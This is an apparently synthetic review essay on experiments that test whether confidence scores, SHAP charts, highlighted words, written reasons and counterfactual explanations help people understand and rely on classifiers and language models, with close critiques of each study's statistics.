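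At the end, participants answered nine multiple-choice questions adapted from an earlier experiment by Wang and Yin. Two asked which features influence the classifier most and least overall, and one asked which feature influenced it most for a particular person. Two asked which of four changes to a person would reverse the prediction. Two were simulation questions, and the last two asked whether a given prediction was right.

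### What people learned about the classifier

The table shows how many more questions people answered correctly, on average, than people in the prediction group.

| Topic | Questions | Score group | Rates group | Chart group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most and least influential features overall | 2 | −0.14 | 0 | +0.96 |
| Most influential feature for one person | 1 | 0 | 0 | +0.64 |
| Change that reverses the prediction | 2 | −0.04 | −0.14 | +0.89 |
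| Output for a new person | 2 | +0.25 | +0.14 | +0.50 |
| Whether a prediction is right | 2 | +0.25 | +0.04 | −0.04 |
| All nine | 9 | +0.3 | 0.0 | +3.0 |

The chart group's advantage was statistically significant for the first four topics. No other difference in the table was significant.

The question about one person described a 54-year-old married man who worked 50 hours a week in sales and had been to community college. In the chart group, 64.3% picked the feature that had influenced the classifier most. None of the 84 people in the other three groups did. About ten of them would have been right if they had picked at random from the eight features, so they probably shared a plausible but wrong idea of what mattered. This makes the man a good example of what a chart can correct, but he is also a favourable example for charts, because the gap would have been smaller if the obvious feature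 had been the right answer.

Papantonis and Belle argue that the chart group can't have just memorised this answer, because the most influential feature differs from person to person. But these participants had already seen 28 local charts. If the same feature was at the top of most of them, remembering it might have been enough to answer the question.

The questions about changes are a harder test, since a SHAP chart doesn't show what a change to the input would do. One question described a 40-year-old unmarried woman with a doctorate, whose income the classifier put below $100,000. Participants had to choose among making her ten years older, moving her to a federal job, changing her status to married, and adding five hours to her work week. Someone who knows which features usually have long bars can guess well without knowing exactly how far the output would move.

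The evidence is weaker for the simulation questions. The chart group's advantage over the prediction group was half a question (confidence interval 0.07 to 0.92), and the score group's was a quarter of a question (−0.35 to 0.85). The researchers compared each group only with the prediction group, so it is unclear whether charts helped more than scores on these questions. On the questions about which features matter overall and which changes reverse a prediction, the chart group's intervals lie entirely above those of the score and rates groups.

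Charts didn't help people judge whether a prediction was right, which is what users most need to know when deciding whether to follow the classifier. Papantonis and Belle point out that everyone had practised a similar judgement throughout the experiment. The two questions that tested this also gave only the person's details and the prediction, so nobody could use a confidence score to answer them.

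The whole test favours charts because most of the questions are about features and none are about, for example, how often the classifier is right when its score is 60%. The result for scores therefore means that seeing a score doesn't help people learn which features the classifier uses, which is unsurprising because the score doesn't include that information. People in the score group may have learned something about the classifier's reliability that the test didn't measure.

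The chart group also had an advantage before the experiment began. Only its members received a lesson on reading the charts, and they had to answer at least two of three questions about them correctly to take part. The test could have removed less careful people, but the group was no better than the rates group at guessing incomes before seeing the display (76.7% against 77.6%). A difference in general ability is unlikely to explain a gap of 64.3% to zero. The results apply only to people who can read a SHAP chart after a short lesson, and can't show whether the local chart, the global chart or the lesson helped most.

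### How well people felt they understood it

The chart group rated its understanding 7.8% higher than the score group did (p = .036) and 8.0% higher than the rates group did (p = .007). These percentages are probably shares of the seven-point scale, which would make each difference a little over half a point. The chart group's ratings were 5.6% higher than the prediction group's, but not significantly so.

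People who had seen only predictions did not clearly feel less informed than people who had seen charts, although they answered three fewer questions correctly. Papantonis and Belle suggest that people who see only a prediction assume the classifier reasons as they do, while people who see its uncertainty become more modest. The score and rates groups gave slightly lower average ratings than the prediction group, which fits this idea, but the gaps were only a little over 2% and the researchers didn't report a test of them.

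High model confidence raised felt understanding by 4.6% across the four groups, or about a third of a point. This doesn't show that seeing a high score makes people think they understand the classifier, because the average includes the prediction group, who never saw a score, and the effect did not differ significantly between groups (p = .08). The effect may come partly from the cases themselves. A classifier is often confident about people with typical combinations of age, education and job, and its answers about them may seem more sensible.

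People also rated their understanding of the classifier 3.2% higher when they were sure of their own answer, and their ratings were highest when both they and the classifier were confident. This suggests that they were partly rating how easy the case seemed.

### Whether decisions improved

| Group | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with help | Gain | Gain when the person was unsure and the classifier confident | Change when both were confident |
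|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 70.5% | 77.9% | 7.4 points | 22.3 points | +4.5 points |
| Score | 74.1% | 78.5% | 4.5 points | 10.7 points | −2.7 points |
| Rates | 77.6% | 79.9% | 2.2 points | 7.1 points | −5.4 points |
| Chart | 76.7% | 78.3% | 1.6 points | 8.0 points | −5.4 points |

Papantonis and Belle conclude that a confidence score is enough to improve accuracy, and that class rates and charts do not improve it further. They base this on final accuracy, which was significantly above the classifier's 75% in every group except the prediction group. Their conclusion is consistent with Bansal and colleagues' findings in language tasks.

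The table supports the conclusion about charts better than the one about scores. The final accuracy of the prediction and score groups differed by only 0.6 points. The prediction group missed significance because its confidence interval began at 74.7%, while the score group's began at 75%. The prediction group also gained the most from the classifier's help, so the experiment gives little reason to think that showing a score improves accuracy more than showing a prediction alone.

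The gains are hard to compare because the groups differed before they received any help on the main cases. People who start at 77% have less room to improve than people who start at 70%. The starting difference may be due to chance or to the 12 practice cases, in which the rates and chart groups had more information to learn from.

Help was most valuable when people were unsure and the classifier was confident, even in the prediction group, who couldn't see its confidence. They could still do well by following the classifier whenever they felt unsure, because its confident answers are more likely to be right. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also found that each extra point of initial self-confidence cut the odds of adopting a conflicting recommendation by about 42%. In the same experiment, seeing an explanation after the prediction raised people's average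 self-confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 but did not make them more accurate.

When both the person and the classifier were confident, accuracy in the chart group fell by 5.4 points. Papantonis and Belle suggest that charts and high scores together may have caused over-reliance, or that people had too much information to keep track of. But accuracy fell by the same amount, or six fewer right answers out of 112, in the rates group, which had no charts. Although the fall counted as significant only in the chart group, the confidence interval there ran from −9.8 points to 0, so there is no good reason to blame the charts.

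The researchers also found that the score group improved significantly overall, but not when they analyzed high-confidence and low-confidence predictions separately. The separate gains were 4.0 and 4.9 points, close to the overall 4.5, but harder to detect with half as many decisions. The researchers call this Simpson's paradox, but in Simpson's paradox a trend disappears or reverses within the subgroups.

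### Whether charts distract people from the score

People in the score group said they relied on the classifier 9.9% more when it was confident (p < .001). Confidence made almost no difference to these ratings in either the rates group or the chart group, so the class rates, rather than distraction by the charts, could explain the chart group's result.

The trust ratings followed a different pattern. Participants gave confident predictions higher trust ratings in the score group (by 6.3%) and the chart group (by 8.4%), but not significantly higher in the rates group. Papantonis and Belle think that class rates made people doubt confident predictions, and that a reasonable-looking chart then reassured them. If so, the reassurance could be a problem, because a chart can look reasonable even when the prediction is wrong.

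In Cau and Spano's loan experiment, the display also stated the classifier's overall accuracy. People still agreed more with confident predictions, and explanations had no detectable effect on this tendency. So people can still use the confidence score when they are told how accurate the classifier is. But Cau and Spano measured agreement, while Papantonis and Belle asked people how much they had relied on the classifier.

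These measures can differ. In 29% of the cases where a person and the classifier agreed, the person rated their reliance below 3 out of 7. Many of these people had presumably reached the same answer by themselves. Switching is a better sign of reliance than agreement, but it isn't the same as trust. When people switched, their reliance ratings were 33% higher than when they didn't, but their trust ratings were only 5.5% higher.

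### Class success rates as a check on the score

A class success rate is meant to help users judge how much to trust a confidence score. Papantonis and Belle give the example of a classifier that reports 80% confidence in an answer but is right only half the time when it gives that answer. A user who sees this success rate has reason to doubt the 80%.

Whether this doubt is justified depends on calibration. Suppose the classifier predicts "over $100,000" for 100 people and is right about 59 of them. If its average confidence in these predictions is 59%, the scores already reflect the class's low success rate. A prediction at 85% can still be right 85% of the time, and a user who trusts it less than that will be too cautious. If the average confidence is 80%, the scores for this class are 21 points too high on average. The display showed users only the success rate, but they also need the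 average confidence to tell these cases apart.

People in the rates group seem to have used the rates. When they were unsure and the classifier was confident, they switched to its answer in 89% of disagreements where it predicted "under $100,000" but in only 41% where it predicted "over $100,000". In the score group, the figures were 60% and 57%.

This comparison is exploratory. The researchers' tests found no significant differences in switching, so they describe the patterns but don't claim to have confirmed them. Their figures imply that each group disagreed with the classifier in about 120 to 160 of the group's 448 decisions. These disagreements are then split by the person's self-confidence, the classifier's confidence and the predicted class, so each percentage is based on an average of 15 to 20 disagreements.

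It is also unclear whether the rates were right for the cases people saw. Papantonis and Belle describe them as recall, which is the share of people in a class whom the classifier recognises. The display instead described precision, the share of predictions of a class that are right. The two can be very different. Suppose the figures really were recall, and take 100 people below the threshold and 100 above it, since the 16 main cases were also split evenly. The classifier would make these predictions:

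| | Actually under $100,000 | Actually over $100,000 | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted under | 91 | 41 | 69% |
| Predicted over | 9 | 59 | 87% |

The predictions the display warned against would then be the more reliable ones. If the figures were precision, as the display said, they would apply to the full census data, where only about a quarter of people are above the threshold. With an even split of people above and below it, both kinds of prediction would be right about 80% of the time. The researchers didn't choose the cases at random, so the true figures may differ, but the warning against "over" predictions was probably too strong either way.

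This offers another explanation for a result in the chart group. When both they and the classifier were unsure, people with charts were more willing to switch to "over" than to "under", and 80% of their switches to "over" were right. The rates group showed the opposite preference. Papantonis and Belle take this as a hint that charts helped people judge each case by itself. But "over" may have usually been right for these cases, whatever the chart looked like.

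Showing a success rate can also make people rely on a classifier when they shouldn't. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) cites an experiment in which stating any accuracy increased reliance, even 50% in a choice between two answers, which is no better than guessing.

### Adding a score to a chart

Everyone in this experiment who saw a chart also saw a score, so the experiment can't show what a score adds for people who already have a chart. Comparing the chart group with the rates group shows only what charts add for people who already have scores and class rates. Someone with a SHAP chart may know which features matter without knowing that the prediction is a close call. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's nine people with charts switched equally often at every level of confidence, so a score might have helped them a lot.

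In *Fostering Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration through Explainable AI and Uncertainty Quantification* (Schauer and Schnurr, 2025), participants classified people's credit scores as poor, standard or good. They saw an AI's recommendation either alone or with a SHAP chart, a certainty score or both. Only the chart and score together significantly improved accuracy and trust. The combination also had positive spillover effects, presumably on decisions participants later made without the AI.

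This experiment was much larger than the income experiment. Schauer and Schnurr's registered plan called for 600 people, 150 in each group, and an AI that was right about 71% of the time. People first classified applicants alone, then with the AI, then alone again. They could then hand their last six decisions over to the AI. The certainty score came from Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a neural network many times with random parts switched off to measure how much its answers vary.

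The accuracy result is more favourable to charts than Papantonis and Belle's, in which people with both displays gained no more than people with a score. With only 28 people per group, the income experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. But showing that the combination is better than a chart or score alone requires a direct comparison between the groups. It isn't enough that only the combination produced a significant gain. If the combination raised accuracy by 5 points and a chart alone by 4, only the larger gain might be significant, even though the score had added just 1 point to the chart.

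Schauer and Schnurr planned to measure accuracy, self-confidence, trust, perceived usefulness and willingness to delegate, but not objective understanding. Their experiment therefore can't confirm the income experiment's clearest finding, that people learn from charts which features a classifier uses. Research that combines the two kinds of information is still uncommon. In *Understanding Uncertainties in Explainable AI*, Förster, Hagn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 92 papers and found that most studied only one source of uncertainty, such as the model, the explanation method or the human user.

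## Highlighted words, written reasons and confidence in language tasks

When the input is text, software can show a feature attribution by highlighting the words that influenced the classifier most. Language models can also write a reason for an answer. Researchers have tested both kinds of explanation, sometimes with far more people than in the income experiments. In the largest of these studies, people who already had a confidence score made no better decisions when they also saw highlighted words or written reasons.

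### Fake hotel reviews

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. They used 800 TripAdvisor reviews of Chicago hotels and 800 fakes written by paid online workers. People are poor at this task. In *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* (2011), which introduced the data, one judge called fewer than 12% of the reviews fake, although half of them were.

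Lai and Tan used a linear classifier, which gives every word a fixed weight and adds up the weights. It classified 87% of the 320 test reviews correctly. Each condition had 80 people, who each judged 20 reviews.

| What people saw with the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The classifier's label | 61.9% |
| The label and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| The label and shaded highlights | 72.5% |
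| The label and a statement that the classifier is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Some people saw highlights without the label. The software marked the ten words with the largest weights but didn't show whether each word suggested a genuine or fake review, because that could have revealed the label. These highlights improved accuracy only slightly. People who saw the better version, which shaded words with larger weights more darkly, were still significantly less accurate than those who saw the label. Lai and Tan suspect that the small improvement came from the three practice reviews. One of these was a fake with "my" highlighted many times, and a participant described looking for the same pattern in later reviews.

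Once people could see the label, highlights helped almost as much as the statement about accuracy. But in this task, people didn't need to understand the classifier to benefit from it. If they follow it equally often when it is right and when it is wrong, then

accuracy = 13% + 0.74 × share of predictions followed

Anything that makes people follow ten more predictions in a hundred therefore raises their accuracy by about seven points. People shown the label and shaded highlights followed 78.7% of the predictions, which gives an accuracy of 71.2% under the formula, close to the 72.5% they achieved. The published figures imply that they followed about 79% of the right predictions and 74% of the wrong ones.

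Highlights on randomly chosen words also made people follow the classifier significantly more often, in 73.4% of cases. The real highlights had a larger effect, so people responded to which words were marked. Still, they would have done better by accepting every label, which would have given them 87% accuracy.

Lai and Tan found that people relied on the classifier more when told its accuracy, even when the stated figure was a false 50%. Adding that 50% meant "correct 5 out of 10 times" reduced reliance by about 10%, to roughly the level among people who saw no accuracy figure.

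In a follow-up, *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), Lai, Liu and Tan coloured words green if they pointed to a genuine review and red if they pointed to a fake, and gave people tutorials on how to recognise fakes. The best performance was not significantly higher than in the first experiment, but trained people could reach a similar level with coloured highlights alone. However, the colours partly reveal the classifier's prediction, because someone who sees mostly red words can guess that it predicted a fake.

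### When people and the model are about equally good

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) wanted to know whether people helped by a model could be more accurate than both the model and people working alone. They noticed that in many earlier experiments, including the hotel and income experiments, the model had been more accurate than the people it was helping, so people could improve by blindly following it. They therefore chose questions on which people and the model were about equally accurate.

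The study had 1,626 participants, with about 100 in each condition. One group judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative, and another did the same for 50 book reviews. A third group answered 20 multiple-choice logic questions of the kind used for US law school admission. The model was right on 84% of the reviews in each set and 65% of the logic questions. In pilot studies, people alone were right on 87% of the beer reviews, 85% of the book reviews and 67% of the logic questions.

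One group in each task worked alone. Everyone else saw the model's answer with a confidence score, and some also saw one of these explanations:

- The first supported only the model's answer.
- The second also supported the next most probable answer.
- The third was adaptive. It supported only the model's answer when the model was confident, and both answers when it was not.

For reviews, LIME chose the words to highlight as explanations. A researcher picked the phrases for an additional version of the adaptive explanation. For the logic questions, no automatic method produced reasonable explanations, so the researchers wrote short arguments based on a preparation book.

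People shown only the model's answer and confidence score were more accurate than both the model and people working alone in all three tasks. On beer reviews, they were right 89% of the time, compared with 84% for the model and 82% for people alone. None of the explanations significantly improved accuracy further in any task.

This null result is more informative than those from the small income experiments. People who saw highlights for the model's answer were right on 88% of the beer reviews. The published figures imply that the effect of the highlights had a 95% confidence interval of about −2.6 to +0.6 percentage points, so the highlights are unlikely to have improved accuracy by as much as one point.

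The confidence score was a good guide to which reviews the model classified correctly. Bansal and colleagues had corrected its calibration, and in both sets the model was right on 24 of the 25 reviews in the more confident half and 18 of the 25 in the less confident half. Someone who followed the model in the more confident half and was right on 82% of the rest without help would score 89% overall, the same as the group with confidence scores. Across the tasks, 24 people described using a confidence cutoff. Their cutoffs averaged 83% for beer reviews and 89% for book reviews.

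But the study doesn't prove that the score caused the improvement, because no group saw the model's answer without the score. The researchers treated scores as already known to be useful and tested only what explanations add.

### Accepting right and wrong answers alike

For beer reviews and logic questions, explanations still made people more willing to accept the model's answers, right or wrong. People who saw an explanation were therefore more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These effects can cancel out in overall accuracy. With 42 right predictions and 8 wrong ones, a gain of one percentage point on the right ones offsets a loss of about five on the wrong ones.

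Book reviews were an exception, which the paper's summary omits. Explaining the model's answer raised accuracy on them by 5% when the model was wrong. Most people could already judge those reviews correctly alone, so they may have noticed obvious errors and become more sceptical. This agrees with Zhang, Buchner and colleagues' finding that highlights helped people catch errors only when the decision was easy. However, any kind of help was less useful for book reviews because, as in the income task, people and the model tended to fail on the same ones.

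The adaptive explanation was meant to make people more careful when the model was unsure. People did agree with the model less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy didn't improve. Bansal and colleagues point out that someone who doubts an answer must still find the right one. The adaptive explanation also gave no warning of errors the model made with high confidence.

People nevertheless found some explanations helpful. In the beer task, 70% of those who saw the adaptive version with hand-picked phrases said the AI's assistance was useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only a score. The corresponding figures were 65% and 49% for book reviews, and 63% and 45% for logic questions. Accuracy was not significantly higher with these explanations in any of the three tasks.

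The explanations don't seem to have distracted people from the AI's confidence score, a possibility that the income experiment with SHAP charts left open. Bansal and colleagues read 409 people's descriptions of how they had used the AI. About 22% mentioned using its confidence, and the share was similar with and without explanations. These descriptions may not match what people looked at.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed data from several experiments, including those on hotel, beer and book reviews. They distinguished between how willing people are to take advice in general and how well they tell right advice from wrong. Across ten datasets, people who disagreed with an AI adopted its answer in 34% of cases when it was right and 20% when it was wrong. Overall, explanations did not clearly improve people's ability to tell right advice from wrong. This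 comparison is rough, because four of the 16 conditions counted as explained advice showed either no AI answer or no explanation.

Berger and colleagues suggest having a person and an AI answer separately, with a second person breaking the tie if they disagree, so that nobody has to judge the AI's advice. This was more accurate than giving people AI advice with explanations in 11 of the 16 comparisons. It was less accurate in three, all from the hotel task, where the second person did little better than chance. It also needs a second person in about a third of cases.

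### Editing a review to lower the model's confidence

The hotel task shows that decisions can improve without anyone understanding the model better. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) used the same hotel reviews to test understanding more directly. Its 173 participants first guessed whether a model had labelled a review genuine or fake, then had three minutes to edit the review to make the model less confident in its label. They could change "My husband and I" to "We", for example, but could not invent rude staff or otherwise change what the guest had experienced.

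Everyone, including the control group, saw the model's confidence change as they edited, so the experiment shows what highlights add for people who can already see how their edits affect confidence. Participants practised on 20 reviews, and every group except the controls saw highlights. After every two practice reviews, they edited a test review without highlights, which measured what they had learned.

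An editing task tests whether people know which words change the predicted probability. Suppose a linear model is 96.8% confident that a review is fake, which is a log-odds of 3.4. Someone who knows that "my" and "family" together contribute 1.5 can remove them, which lowers the log-odds to 1.9 and the confidence to 87%. The same knowledge might not help in a simulation test, where people predict the model's label for a new review. They have to weigh all the words together, and a review containing "my" may have many others that push the prediction toward genuine.

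Arora and colleagues used a linear model and BERT, a neural network that takes account of each word's context. Each group had about 25 people. The table shows their results, and the last two columns come from the test reviews.

| Model and help during practice | Labels guessed correctly | Average drop in confidence | Labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, no highlights | 53.1% | 5.9 points | 15.0% |
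| Linear model, its own word weights | 54.5% | 8.9 points | 16.0% |
| BERT, no highlights | 57.1% | 9.2 points | 12.4% |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 points | 7.7% |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 points | 13.6% |
| BERT, word weights from a linear imitator | 60.5% | 14.9 points | 21.3% |
| BERT, the same weights and a list of key words | 55.7% | 23.6 points | 31.6% |

No explanation significantly improved people's guesses about the label. In the editing test, the two local attribution methods, LIME and integrated gradients, didn't help people with BERT either. Integrated gradients did help people edit a review while its highlights were on the screen, and their edits lowered the model's confidence by 16.5 points on average, compared with 10.7 for the controls. But people didn't learn anything from the highlights that helped them with the next review.

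The linear imitator was more useful. Arora and colleagues trained it to copy BERT's labels on about 13,700 other hotel reviews, and it matched BERT on 88.2% of them. They highlighted words according to the imitator's weights and, for one group, also listed the 20 strongest words for each label. That group lowered BERT's confidence by 14.3 points more than the controls did, adjusting for which reviews people saw (confidence interval 8.7 to 19.9).

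The evidence for word weights without a list is weaker. Arora and colleagues describe the benefit for the linear model as significant, but the interval in their table (−0.2 to 6.0 points) includes zero. The interval for the imitator's weights without the list (−0.7 to 10.7 points) also includes zero.

A list of key words has two advantages over highlights on a single review. It applies to every review, whereas BERT can treat the same word differently in different contexts. It also includes words that aren't in the review, so people can use it to find words to add. About 18% of the words people inserted in the test reviews came from the list, which they could no longer see.

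This suggests that Papantonis and Belle's participants may have relied heavily on the global chart to learn which changes would reverse a prediction.

### Confidence and cited evidence in a quiz tournament

Many AI systems now write reasons for their answers, and people use them for questions with no fixed list of answers. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied this use in a quiz tournament with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. Other people had built the agents from models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since overtaken. In one part of each game, a team agreed on an answer and then saw answers from two agents, each with a confidence score and a written reason. The team could then change its answer.

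The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and their final answers were right 81.7% of the time. Choosing one of the two agents' answers at random would have been right 59.4% of the time. When a team started with a wrong answer and an agent offered the right one, the team failed to switch in only 3.9% of cases. This rose to 64.5% (20 of 31 cases) when the other agent agreed with the team's wrong answer.

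Confidence scores were only weakly related to whether teams switched. When people and agents disagreed, choosing the more confident answer worked little better than chance. Asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one agent answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87%.

Different builders made the agents, so a 93% score from one was not on the same scale as an 87% score from another. Each agent's scores might have helped teams compare that agent's own answers. But teams chose new pairs of agents as the tournament went on, so they had little time to learn how to interpret each agent's scores. A user with a single classifier doesn't face this problem.

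Reasons that cited specific clues in the question worked better and were associated with a 12% increase in teams abandoning wrong answers. In one case, one agent agreed with a team's answer with 95% confidence, while another gave a different answer with 80% confidence. The players preferred the second agent's reason because it cited the question, and they switched to its answer, which was correct.

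Gor and colleagues also compared 57 features of the written reasons. How well a reason cited evidence was among the best predictors of both whether the answer was right and whether teams chose it. Other features predicted only one of these. For example, teams often chose reasons with quotation marks, but these were only a weak sign that the answer was right. An agent could therefore persuade people by quoting a question it hadn't understood.

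The comparison between confidence scores and written reasons rests on few decisions. Gor and colleagues used recordings of the games to code how teams chose when they weren't just adopting an answer both agents gave. Their percentages imply that teams relied on confidence in about 11 such decisions, 6 of them correct, and on the written reasons in about 30, 25 of them correct. In most of the others, teams relied on their own knowledge.

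The researchers didn't vary the scores or the reasons themselves, either. An agent may write a better reason when the question is easier for it, in which case the reason would be a sign of a good answer without being what persuaded the team. (These reasons defended an answer. Researchers have also tried explaining the uncertainty itself, for instance in fact-checking.)

### Longer reasons and inflated estimates

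A written reason can also make an answer seem more reliable than it is. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people read a language model's answers and explanations and estimate the probability that each answer was right. The questions were multiple-choice exam items or short trivia questions, and the answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o. Participants never saw the model's own predicted probability, so they had to judge from the text and what they already knew.

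People who saw the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. The choice of questions may have contributed to this. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions across the whole range of model confidence, so the set included many more low-confidence questions than a typical user would meet, and the models answered only 50% to 63% correctly. Someone who expected a model's usual accuracy would have guessed too high even if the explanations hadn't misled them.

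The effect of length is harder to explain this way. In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations of three lengths, each in low-, medium- and high-confidence versions. People gave higher estimates when the explanation was longer, although the extra text didn't make the answers more accurate. For the multiple-choice questions it couldn't have, because the model chose its answer before writing the explanation.

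The wording of the explanations also mattered. Steyvers and colleagues matched an explanation's opening words to the model's predicted probability, for example by starting with an expression of doubt when the probability was low, so that the wording conveyed the confidence score. People's estimates were then closer to the models' real accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

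## Explaining the confidence score, or drawing uncertainty into the chart

In most experiments so far, people who saw both a confidence score and an explanation saw them side by side, and the explanation was about the classifier's answer, not its score. Someone who sees "55% confident" may want to know why it isn't 90%, and can only work that out from a SHAP chart by adding up the bars. Some researchers have therefore tried to explain the score itself, and others have shown uncertainty on the chart's bars.

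### What would have to change for the score to change

In *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2023) use counterfactuals to explain why a model is as confident as it is. Miller had argued that a probability is a poor explanation because it doesn't include a cause, and in this paper the researchers look for the causes of the probability.

Le and colleagues look for counterfactual explanations that change the confidence score but not the answer, whereas counterfactual explanations usually give a change that would reverse the answer. Suppose a model is 70% confident that an employee will leave the company, and a manager asks why it isn't 40% or less. The explanation might be that the score would have been 40% if the employee's daily pay had been 400 instead of 300.

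To find such a change, the user picks a threshold *T*, such as 40%. Let *x* be the real employee, *x*′ an altered version and *U* the confidence score. The method searches for the *x*′ that minimises

distance(*x*, *x*′) + |*U*(*x*′) − *T*|

under two conditions. *U*(*x*′) must lie on the other side of *T* from *U*(*x*), and the predicted class must stay the same. The distance adds up the changes in all the features, after dividing each by how much that feature typically varies, so that a year of age can be compared with a dollar of pay. The first term favours small changes, and the second favours scores close to the threshold the user asked about.

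The score here is the gap between the two class probabilities, |2*p* − 1|, not the predicted probability of the chosen class. For two classes, this is the same rescaling that Delaunay found in Ollama. The table shows an example from the income task, a married 63-year-old who works 12 hours a week in a service job. The last column converts the scores back into probabilities.

| Occupation | Confidence shown | Predicted probability of "under $50,000" |
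|---|---|---|
| Service (actual) | 57.8% | 78.9% |
| Skilled specialty | 42.1% | 71.1% |
| Manager | 30.1% | 65.1% |

A user who reads 30.1% as the chance that the answer is right will think the model is probably wrong, even though its predicted probability is 65%.

The researchers designed two displays. One is a table, much like this one, that lists the real person's details next to one or two altered versions and marks what changed. The other plots the confidence score against one feature, with the person's other details held fixed. It shows a score for each occupation, or a curve over the whole range of a number such as daily pay. The table can show changes to several features at once, which the plot can't, but the plot makes trends and maximums easier to see.

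### Predicting which person gets the highest score

Le and colleagues ran two studies with 90 people each, one on the income task and one on predicting which employees will leave. In each study, 30 people saw tables, 30 saw plots and 30 saw no explanation. Each of the ten questions described three people for whom the model, a logistic regression, had predicted the same class. Participants had to pick the one with the highest confidence score, so this was a simulation test of the score rather than the predicted class. They gained a point for a right choice, lost two for a wrong one and scored zero for saying they didn't have enough information. Guessing at random would lose a point per question on average, so participants who didn't know were better off saying they lacked information.

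*Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, gives more detailed results. Both displays led to higher test scores than no explanation. In the income study, the effect size *r* was 0.41 for tables (p = .005) and 0.62 for plots (p < .001). In the employee study, it was 0.85 for tables and 0.87 for plots. An *r* of 0.41 means a randomly chosen person with tables would outscore a randomly chosen person with no explanation about 70% of the time, and an *r* of 0.85 means about 92% of the time (counting ties as half). Tables and plots did not differ significantly in either study.

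These effects are large, but the test favoured the explanations. One question described three people who were identical except for their occupations (service, manager and skilled specialty), and the explanation showed the confidence scores for the same three occupations. In a logistic regression, each feature adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, so the occupations come in the same order for everyone with the same predicted class. Participants could therefore answer the question from the order shown in the explanation. The comparison group saw only the predicted class, without confidence scores. The studies show that people can learn how the confidence score behaves from explained scores, but they don't show how much people would have learned from the scores alone.

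People with explanations also rated their trust in the model higher in both studies. In the income study, plots produced more trust and more satisfaction than tables, but in the employee study they did not. The statistics for these ratings look too strong for the number of people. The effect of tables on trust in the income study was *r* = 0.21 with p < .001, but with 30 people per group an effect of that size should have a p-value of about .16. The published values fit if the researchers counted each person's eight ratings as eight separate observations, which overstates the evidence. (The 2023 paper also says that all the effects on understanding and trust were above 0.41, while the earlier version lists 0.21 and 0.34 for the effect of tables on trust.)

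Participants in these studies did not have to decide whether to follow the model, so we can't tell whether their higher trust was deserved. Le and colleagues leave the effect on decisions to later work.

### How people used the tables and the plots

After each question, participants wrote why they chose their answer. Le and colleagues coded 1,112 of these comments from participants who were shown explanations. Depending on the study and the display, between 77% and 89% of the coded reasons accompanied correct answers.

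With tables, people tended to look for the most similar example instead of a trend. In one question, participants chose among employees with daily rates of 200, 201 and 247. One who had seen an example at 400 with a high score chose 247 because it was closest to 400, although the score rose as pay fell. Others refused to apply an example to anyone who differed from it. One had seen how pay affected a sales representative's score and wasn't sure it would affect a laboratory technician's in the same way. Participants gave this reason for not answering 21 times with tables and never with plots. The worry was unnecessary for a logistic regression, but it would be sensible for many other models, because the effect of pay could depend on the job.

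People with plots saw the trends more easily but were reluctant to extend them. They said 15 times that a question went beyond the range of the plot, compared with three times for people with tables.

People misread numbers used as labels in both tables and plots. In the employee study, job levels appeared as numbers, and people assumed that the score rose steadily with the level, when it peaked at level 2. This mistake accounted for 39 of the 41 wrong reasons about such features with tables and 21 of the 27 with plots. It never occurred in the income study, which used words such as "Manager".

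For features such as age and pay, 50 of the 62 wrong reasons came from reading the trend backwards. Some people also picked the category with the lowest score instead of the highest. One possible cause is that a high score for "under $50,000" goes with signs of a low income, so people have to keep two opposite directions in mind.

With two classes, explaining this score is close to explaining the prediction, because both depend on the same predicted probability. Changes that lower the confidence would eventually reverse the prediction if taken further. So the method lets users ask a new question, but it doesn't give them information from outside the model's output, such as whether the age or income it received was accurate.

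### When the inputs are uncertain

A classifier can give a high probability from a faulty measurement. If a thermometer reads two degrees too high, the classifier will calculate its output from the wrong temperature, and users can't detect the error from the predicted probability. Conversely, a probability of 55% may come from accurate measurements of a borderline case.

In *Show or Suppress?*, Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021) studied how uncertain inputs affect an attribution chart. Their model uses five chemical properties to score red wines from 0 to 100. It is a regression model, so it has no class probabilities, but participants used its score to accept or reject each wine. The charts were made with LIME, and the length of each bar was a weight multiplied by the reading for that property. An error in the reading would therefore change the bar by the weight times that error. The researchers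 simulated many plausible readings for each wine and recorded how much the bars varied.

Their first remedy, called Show, adds this variation to the chart. They initially drew it as a shape around each bar, but many people in a pilot study couldn't learn to read it, so they printed a number such as "±1.0" next to the bar instead. The number is half the width of a range that has a 90% chance of containing the true value.

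The second remedy, called Suppress, makes the chart depend less on uncertain readings. When LIME fits its linear model, Wang and colleagues add a penalty,

λ × sum of (uncertainty of the reading × its weight)²

so that a large weight on an uncertain reading becomes costly, and LIME shifts some of it to other features. A larger λ makes the shift stronger. In the example below, only the readings for alcohol and vinegar taint were uncertain.

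| Property | Ordinary bar | Suppressed bar |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | +2.5 | +1.3 |
| Vinegar taint | −1.2 | −0.5 |
| pH | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| Sulphates | +0.5 | +0.7 |
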